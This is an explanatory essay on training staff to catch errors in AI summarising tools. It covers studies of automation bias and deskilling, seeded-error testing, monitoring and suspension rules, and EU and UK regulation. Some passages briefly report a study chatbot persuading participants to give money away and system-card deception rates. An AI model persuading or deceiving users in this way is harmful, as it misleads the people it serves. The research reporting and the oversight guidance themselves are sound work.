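Many evaluations of AI training ask people how much they have learned. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model going through training. Players choose the next word, imitate example answers and then pick the response that would earn a higher reward. The analysis covers 274 American adults who took part in December 2025. Those who played averaged 55.22 on a ten-question literacy scale, compared with 51.44 for those who watched a video on the history of AI, or about 5.5 compared with 5.1 on each seven-point question.

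The difference is statistically significant, but the participants rated themselves. One item that improved was choosing a useful tool to program an AI, a skill that a short game about training is unlikely to have taught. The scale probably measures confidence as well as ability.

Fan and colleagues usefully measured behaviour too. Afterwards, a chatbot tried to persuade each participant to give to charity, hand over money for no stated cause or choose a particular hotel. The odds that it succeeded were 42% lower among those who had played (p = 0.045). But resisting persuasion is a different skill from finding a wrong date in a summary. Persuasion also fell somewhat in the charity scenario, which involved no deception, so the players may have become harder to persuade in general.

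Longer courses have the same problem when they rely on surveys. After Gogovi's 13-week course, students reported much more confidence in detecting hallucinations (a rise of 1.45 standard deviations), but these preliminary results do not show whether they detected more. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* found that people with higher AI literacy reported verifying more. Literacy had no significant direct link with harmful over-reliance once the analysis accounted for such habits, and the study could not show that literacy caused people to verify more.

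### Confidence in the tool and effort spent checking

Even staff who can check AI output well may stop doing so. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically, how much effort it took compared with working without AI, and how confident they were in the tool and in themselves. People who were more confident in the tool reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more.

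The survey's data are too limited to show that AI makes people think less, though it is often treated as evidence of this. Participants described their own thinking from memory, and some confused an easier task with less careful thought. Everyone answered at one point in time, so the survey can't show whether confidence in the tool reduces effort or people who dislike checking persuade themselves that the tool is reliable. Less effort can also be sensible. If a tool copies dates of birth correctly 999 times in 1,000, a caseworker should spend less time on them than on a risk assessment.

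As a manager, I would worry about staff being more confident in the tool than its accuracy justifies, and the survey didn't measure accuracy. An office can check for overconfidence by asking staff how many of 100 typical outputs they expect to be wrong, then comparing their estimates with an audit. If they expect 2 errors and the audit finds 9, the training should begin with those 9 errors.

### Losing skills through disuse

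A caseworker has to know what a proper case history looks like to notice that an AI summary has left out an injury. People usually learn this by writing case histories themselves, and a summarising tool takes that practice away.

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help find polyps in some examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after this change. Physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 physicians were experienced, with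 more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting the 734 with AI, and a 74% higher workload could by itself make physicians less thorough. The patients may also have differed. Physicians found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it. If the AI was helping, this low figure suggests something besides lost skill reduced detection in the second period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The physicians may instead have got used to waiting for the tool's prompt, a habit they might drop quickly.

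The finding is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but I wouldn't use the six points as an estimate of how much skill people lose by using AI. Research on pilots suggests what to monitor. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots had kept their aircraft-handling skills fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. In the same way, a caseworker might still write good sentences but be slower to notice that two injuries form a pattern.

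Staff may also learn to repeat a tool's mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. In their new experiments, warnings reduced this effect. If a summarising tool regularly leaves out mental-health details, staff who read hundreds of its summaries may come to see those details as optional.

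The simplest way for staff to keep their skills is to do some of the work by hand. For the invented team with 40 files a month, doing four by hand, at 15 minutes each instead of 5, would add 40 minutes a month. If a colleague reviews those four, the team also learns how often its staff make mistakes without the tool, which it needs to know for the break-even calculation. New staff should do more of their files by hand because they are still learning the skill. No trial has established the right proportion, so one file in ten is only a starting point.

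### A half-day session

The following session is for ten caseworkers who use a summarising tool. Beforehand, two experienced colleagues collect short outputs that the tool produced from the office's own files, remove identifying details and attach the relevant notes. They check each output against the notes until they have 12 correct ones and 12 with one known error each. At least four of the errors should be omissions. The organisers split the outputs into two sets of 12, each with six errors.

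| Time | What staff do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:45 | Judge the first set alone, marking each error and the note that proves it | Gives a starting detection rate |
| 0:45–1:30 | Go through all 12 answers, opening the source of each error | Experiments on experiencing failures and on feedback |
| 1:30–1:45 | Break | |
| 1:45–2:10 | Learn the two or three most common failure patterns from the office's audit | Mixed evidence |
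| 2:10–2:45 | List what a summary must cover, search a practice file for omissions and get the answer after each attempt | Judgement |
| 2:45–3:10 | Handle a file with unreadable letters: decide whether to stop, write to the right person and explain the check to a colleague | Judgement |
| 3:10–3:55 | Judge the second set alone | Measures the change |
| 3:55–4:15 | See the results and compare them with the first test | Judgement |

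The session opens with the tool's mistakes rather than its successes, which suppliers usually show first. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that radiologists in the mammography experiment first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility before the wrong ones appeared. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which an early failure made people less inclined to follow later advice. They also warn that a bad first impression can put people off a useful tool, so half of the session's outputs are correct.

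The best evidence for practice with a high share of errors and full feedback comes from research on visual search. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded with short practice periods in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. People then kept their better habits when targets became rare again. This suggests that a 15-minute refresher every few weeks may do more than an annual course, although nobody seems to have tested this on AI summaries.

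Wolfe's participants became more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from other objects. An office has to watch for the same thing by counting how many correct outputs staff reject. Imagine these results for the ten caseworkers, who together face 60 wrong and 60 correct outputs in each test:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 24 of 60 (40%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
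| Correct outputs rejected | 5 of 60 (8%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Much of the rise to a 65% catch rate comes from staff being more suspicious of all outputs, including correct ones. If the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 outputs, staff at the new rates would catch 12 or 13 more errors and wrongly question about 158 more correct outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a false alarm takes to settle and how much harm a missed error does.

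Five caseworkers should take the first set first and the other five should start with the second, so that an easier second set isn't mistaken for learning. The scores are too rough to rank individuals, because with only six errors, a change from two to four proves little about one person. A third test after three months would show whether any gain lasted.

Other groups have used parts of this format. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended an introductory lecture and then practised with a chatbot. In *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, human-resources and finance professionals review documents containing planted errors. The trial measures both whether they find problems and whether they escalate them. No experiment described here has tested the whole session, so its length, the omission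 exercise and the escalation exercise are based on judgement.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Organisations in the European Union also have a legal duty regarding their staff's knowledge of AI under Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It covers providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. As first written, it required both to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them.

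The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers now "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller enterprises.

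Even the original text required only an organisation's best efforts, so employees never all had to reach a fixed standard. The amendment removed the target that had let an authority check whether staff knew enough for their work. An organisation could now probably comply by running a reasonable programme that left its staff no better at catching errors. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reads the amendment as requiring no specific outcome, and expects organisations in practice to document training and awareness programmes but not to certify individual competence. Deployers of high-risk systems still have more specific training duties under Article 26(2).

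Under the new text, organisations must still consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the context in which the system is used, and the people it is used on. Giving a hospital's nurses and accountants the same online course fits that poorly. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives, so expectations may become clearer. A hospital that keeps the outputs from its half-day session, the date and the group's two detection rates will have a record of its measures. It will also know whether they worked, although the amended article doesn't require it to check.

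## Testing, documenting and monitoring the tool

A detection rate from a training session applies to one version of a tool and one kind of work. If the supplier later changes the model, nobody knows whether the rate still holds. An institution needs to collect its own evidence before staff rely on a tool and for as long as they rely on it.

### What to ask the supplier

The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page of its online guide to the EU's AI Act, lists what a supplier must put in the instructions for a "high-risk" system. Many office tools fall outside that category, but any buyer can use the list to ask for similar information.

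| Ask about | A useful answer | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Summaries of case files up to 400 pages, for a social worker to check" | "Works on any document" |
| Known failures | A list, with how often each one occurs | "AI can make mistakes" |
| Tests on similar work | Error counts on realistic case files, and who marked them | A score in a general exam |
| Different groups | Omission rates for women's and men's files | Nobody has tested this |
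| Model changes | Written notice, and time to test the new version first | "We improve continuously" |
| Logs | The buyer can export every output with its sources and model version | Only the supplier can see them |

Article 13 covers most of the items in this table but only some model changes. The instructions must describe changes the supplier had planned by the time of the system's first formal assessment. A buyer who wants warning of any other update has to require it in the contract.

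The supplier should state whether an accuracy figure refers to single statements or whole summaries. If a supplier refuses to share its test results, the tool may still be good, but the institution has to do all the testing itself.

### Model cards and system cards

Suppliers often answer questions about testing with a link to a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed this format as a short document covering a model's intended uses, the data behind it, its test results for different groups and its known limits. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish system cards with their main models. These are much longer and concentrate on safety tests, such as whether the model helps with dangerous requests or deceives its users.

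A manager with no technical background can learn something from either kind of card. The sections on intended use and limitations may include a warning against the work the office is planning. Some cards also give rates of hallucination or deception, such as the 2.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

A model card describes the model, but the office is buying a product built around it. The supplier adds its own instructions, search program and document reader. If the document reader can't handle handwriting, the summaries will leave out handwritten letters however good the model is, and no model card will include this. The product may also run on a different version of the model from the one in the card. It is worth asking the supplier which card applies and spending 20 minutes reading it, but a card can't replace a test on the office's own files.

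### Testing the tool alone

The first test compares the tool's output with the facts, without testing how staff use it. Suppose a council wants to use a summarising tool. Two experienced caseworkers draw 150 files at random from the past year and agree what counts as a serious error, such as one that could change a decision about someone's safety. They write down the key facts in each file before they see its summary. At 15 minutes a file, this takes nearly 38 hours.

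They should also try a separate set of difficult files, such as very long ones, poor scans and families in which two children share an initial. These show where the tool fails, but mixing them with the random files would distort the error rate. The council can look for the kind of bias that the London School of Economics researchers found by running some files twice, changing only whether the notes describe a man or a woman.

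Suppose the caseworkers find no serious errors in the 150 summaries. If the tool's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. A tool with a 1% rate would pass this test more than one time in five, and a tool with a 2% rate would pass about one time in 20. The result therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 2%. Dividing three by the number of summaries checked is a quicker way to get the same figure (3 ÷ 150 = 2%).

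| Outputs tested without a serious error | The rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For a council that produces 2,000 summaries a year, a 2% rate would mean 40 serious errors. One serious error among the 150 would raise the limit to about 3.1%.

The calculation assumes that the caseworkers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to 2.5%. It also assumes that the outputs are independent. Checking 150 statements from five summaries is a much weaker test, because one misread document can cause errors in many statements.

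### Testing staff and tool together

In the next test, the organisers place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the tool's outputs to find out how many of them staff catch. If staff catch 28 of 40, the detection rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%. If a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 letters, staff might therefore miss from 9 to 23 of them. The cautious choice for the break-even calculation is 55%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeded errors.

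The average can also hide a serious weakness. The 28 catches might be 18 of 20 false statements and 10 of 20 omissions. If four in five of the tool's real errors are omissions, staff will catch about 58% of its errors, not 70%. The organisers should therefore use the same mix of errors they found when they tested the tool alone. Like the training session, the test should also include correct outputs.

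Neither test shows whether the tool changes what staff decide. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four medical experiments. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI system (simulated in most of the experiments) and then gave a final diagnosis. The paper reports totals of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the participants listed for each experiment add up to only 314, 274 of them in the endoscopy study.

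| Experiment | Final answers agreeing with the AI | Share of those that were wrong | Clinicians changed their answer | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 11% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 4% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 27% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Knee scans (MRI) | 71% | 9% | 6% | 0.00 |

The influence index is the clinicians' agreement with the AI after seeing its advice minus their agreement beforehand, both adjusted for chance. Zero means the advice did not increase this adjusted agreement.

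Agreement looks similar in all four experiments, but much of it came from clinicians who already thought the same as the AI, and some of it was agreement on wrong answers. In the ECG experiment, about 21% of all final answers matched a wrong answer from the AI (27% of 79%), compared with about 3% for the X-rays. A hospital that tracked only agreement would have rated the ECG tool more highly.

The index also rises when clinicians adopt wrong advice, so more influence isn't always better. The highest score comes from just seven orthopaedic specialists judging 12 images each. The score of zero for knee scans is puzzling, since every subgroup in that experiment scored between 0.03 and 0.18. Small differences between scores therefore deserve little weight.

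Campagner and colleagues advise against using all their measures at once. An office can use just the simpler before-and-after comparison from Schemmer and colleagues. If staff hardly ever change their answers after seeing the tool's output, the tool isn't improving decisions and is worth using only if it saves time.

### How long a pilot should last

People use a tool differently in the third month than on the first day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic decision tools addressed this change. They divide a tool's overall effect into an immediate effect, which appears on first use, and a habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the tool.

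Suppose a tool raises the share of correct decisions by 8 percentage points in its first week, but staff become less careful and the gain falls to 2 points after three months. The immediate effect is 8 points and the habituation effect is −6 points. A one-week pilot would miss the habituation effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering when people start and stop using the tool. With 12 caseworkers, for example, three would use it throughout, three would never use it, three would start halfway and three would stop halfway. Just after the halfway point, comparing the new starters with those who never use the tool gives its immediate effect. Comparing the constant users with the new starters gives the habituation effect. Comparing those who have just stopped with those who never use the tool shows whether using it has affected people's unaided work.

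Twelve people are too few for precise results, and Wang and Baiocchi designed their method for tools that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial. Still, any office can repeat its seeded-error test after three months. This is much simpler than their method and would reveal a large decline.

### Handling seeded errors safely

A seeded error could hurt someone if it gets into a real file. If an organiser deletes a penicillin allergy from a summary and a tired nurse misses the omission, the test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Nobody should seed an error in a live record. The safest arrangement is a separate session with copies of closed cases, with names removed and a clear mark on every page.

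Sessions like this probably overstate the detection rate, because staff know they are taking a test. A more realistic method is to put whole dummy cases into the normal queue, so that no real family is affected if staff miss the error. The system should block the dummy case from leaving the office and reveal the error as soon as the person finishes. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial.

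Staff should know beforehand that errors will be seeded and why, but not when. Secret tests would make them distrust their managers, who rely on staff to report real errors. The results should go to the team as group figures and stay out of individual appraisals. One person needs to list every seeded error and confirm at the end that each has been removed.

### What to log and who should read it

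Once staff start using the tool for real work, its log should let someone reconstruct, months later, what happened. For each output, the log should record the date, the user, the request, the documents the tool opened, any it failed to read and the model version. It should also keep the text the tool wrote and the text the caseworker saved, so that reviewers can see what staff corrected without asking them to fill in another form.

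A log can contain as much sensitive information as the file itself, so access to it has to be just as strict. Managers shouldn't use the log to rank staff by speed, since people would respond by checking less.

Someone also has to review the tool's records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with authority to act, a defined trigger for intervention, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

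Staff need a quick way to report errors, ideally a button beside the output that opens a form. The form can include fields for what was wrong, what the file shows and whether anyone acted on the error. The reviewer should reply to each report, because people stop reporting when nothing seems to happen.

The reviewer should also check a random sample of outputs, such as 50 a month, because a fall in reports doesn't prove that the tool has improved. At five minutes per output, this takes just over four hours a month.

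### Model updates and suspension

The council should test the tool again when the model changes, even if the product keeps its name, and when there is a change to the search program, the supplier's instructions to the model or the kind of file that staff give it. The council can reuse its 150 files, whose key facts it has already written down, so the only work in the second test is the marking. It shouldn't give those files to the supplier, who could adjust the tool to do well on them.

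When the tool's layout changes, the office should retest the staff rather than the tool, because how many errors they catch depends partly on what they see. It should also retest them after a major improvement in accuracy, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare.

Some suppliers change the model without notice. Running the same ten files through the tool every week can reveal a sudden breakdown, but it can miss a smaller rise in errors. The ten files would show at least one error 97% of the time if the error rate jumped to 30%, but only 26% of the time if it rose to 3%.

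The institution should decide in advance what would make it suspend the tool, while nobody is under pressure to meet a deadline. A single serious error that made it into a decision about someone's safety is enough reason to stop and investigate. Other sensible reasons are an unannounced model change, a missing log, and having nobody qualified to check the tool.

For less serious errors, a numerical limit helps. Suppose the council accepts a 2% error rate and audits 50 outputs a month. If the true rate were 2%, the audit would find one error a month on average, and four or more in less than one month in 50. Four errors are therefore a good reason to suspend the tool. However, a smaller increase could take months to trigger this limit. If the rate rose to 5%, the audit would find four or more errors in only about a quarter of months, so the reviewer should also add up the results over several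 months.

Any team manager should be able to suspend the tool without asking permission, and staff then need enough time to do the work by hand.

### A one-page record for colleagues

Most staff will never read the test report. They need a page like this one, for an invented tool called CaseBrief:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is it? | CaseBrief drafts a summary of a family's case file. A language model writes the text, so false statements can read as well as true ones. |
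| What may I use it for? | Taking over a case or preparing for a review meeting. |
| What must I not use it for? | Risk ratings, court statements or any decision made without opening the notes. |
| What does it read? | Typed notes and letters in the case folder. It can't read handwriting. It lists the files it skipped. |
| How did we test it? | In October 2026 we compared 150 summaries with their files. We found no serious errors, so the rate is probably below 1 in 50. We found 19 smaller errors, mostly wrong dates. |
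| What do we tend to miss? | We planted 40 mistakes. We caught 18 of 20 false statements but only 10 of 20 omissions. |
| What must I check? | Injuries, court orders and who lives in the home, against the original notes. Then search the file for "hospital" and "police". |
| What if I find a mistake? | Correct it and press "Report". If anyone has acted on it, phone Maya Lewis the same day. |
| Who can stop it? | Any team manager, immediately. We then write summaries by hand. |
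| Which version is this? | Version 3.2, with the model of 2 September 2026. We test again after every model change, and by April 2027 at the latest. |
| What do families know? | We tell them in our privacy notice that we use it. They can ask to see a summary and have mistakes corrected. |

Suppliers' leaflets don't usually include a row about what staff miss, but a busy caseworker can use it to decide where to spend the next five minutes. Before publishing the page, the council should show it to someone who has never used CaseBrief and ask whether they could use the tool for a court statement. If they have to guess, the council should rewrite the page.

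### What the EU AI Act will require

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act will turn some of these practices into legal duties, but only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the safety laws in Annex I already regulate. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the Annex III fields. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin advises organisations not to wait despite the delay, because the underlying obligations are the same and take considerable time to prepare for.

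It isn't obvious whether a summarising tool counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems in the Annex III fields if they pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. But Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, and that they don't apply when a system is part of a larger one whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. A tool that drafts summaries for an archive and one that contributes to a benefits decision could therefore be classified differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples, which a buyer should compare with its planned use.

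Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions that cover, among other things, the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and how to collect and interpret the logs.

Article 14 also places the first duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, as the 44 trained physicians showed when they scored lower with flawed advice. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for this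 bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can build in a warning, but staff also need time to check the output, which only the hospital or council can give them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* says deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately.

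Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Someone may question a social work decision years later, so a council should weigh a longer period against data protection law. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. When an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people too.

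The Act does not generally require testing overseers with seeded errors or measuring their detection rate. An organisation could appoint a trained overseer with full authority to reject outputs and still not know that this person misses half the omissions.

### Public records in Britain and a rule for health care

The AI Act doesn't normally apply to a council in England. Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. It is mandatory for central government departments and some of their associated bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the rest of the public sector to use it, so a caseworker may find no record of the council's tool.

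Making the standard mandatory clearly increased the number of published records. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The total later reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Even so, the official responsible for the rollout told the Open Government Partnership that teams don't immediately submit records just because a meeting has agreed they should. Her team had to draw up a plan for engaging with departments.

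The template for departments' records has a short first tier for the public and a second with more detail on each tool's operation and impact. It is harder to say how fully departments comply. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. That excludes the departments' associated public bodies and any tool that nobody had identified. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) notes that departments describe their own tools, no regulator reviews the records, and there are no penalties for failing to update them.

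*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The registers rarely had fields for risks, appeals or external evaluation, and those that requested more information often had many blank fields. Transparency statements became mandatory in Australia in February 2025, but *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) reports that many departments and agencies have failed to make theirs accessible or informative. Staff can therefore use a public record to learn that a tool exists, but they will usually need the internal page to learn how it fails.

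Health care in England has stricter rules for some tools. In April 2025 NHS England published guidance on AI systems that transcribe consultations and draft clinical notes. NHS England expects organisations to carry out a data protection assessment and to assess clinical risks under the NHS's digital safety standards, which require a hazard log and a clinical safety officer. In June 2025 its national chief clinical information officer warned NHS organisations that non-compliant products were still in wide use. The warning came only weeks after the guidance and didn't include a rate of compliance, so it doesn't show how well hospitals follow the rules now. A nurse who wants to know whether a tool has been through this process can ask the hospital's clinical safety officer for the tool's hazard log.
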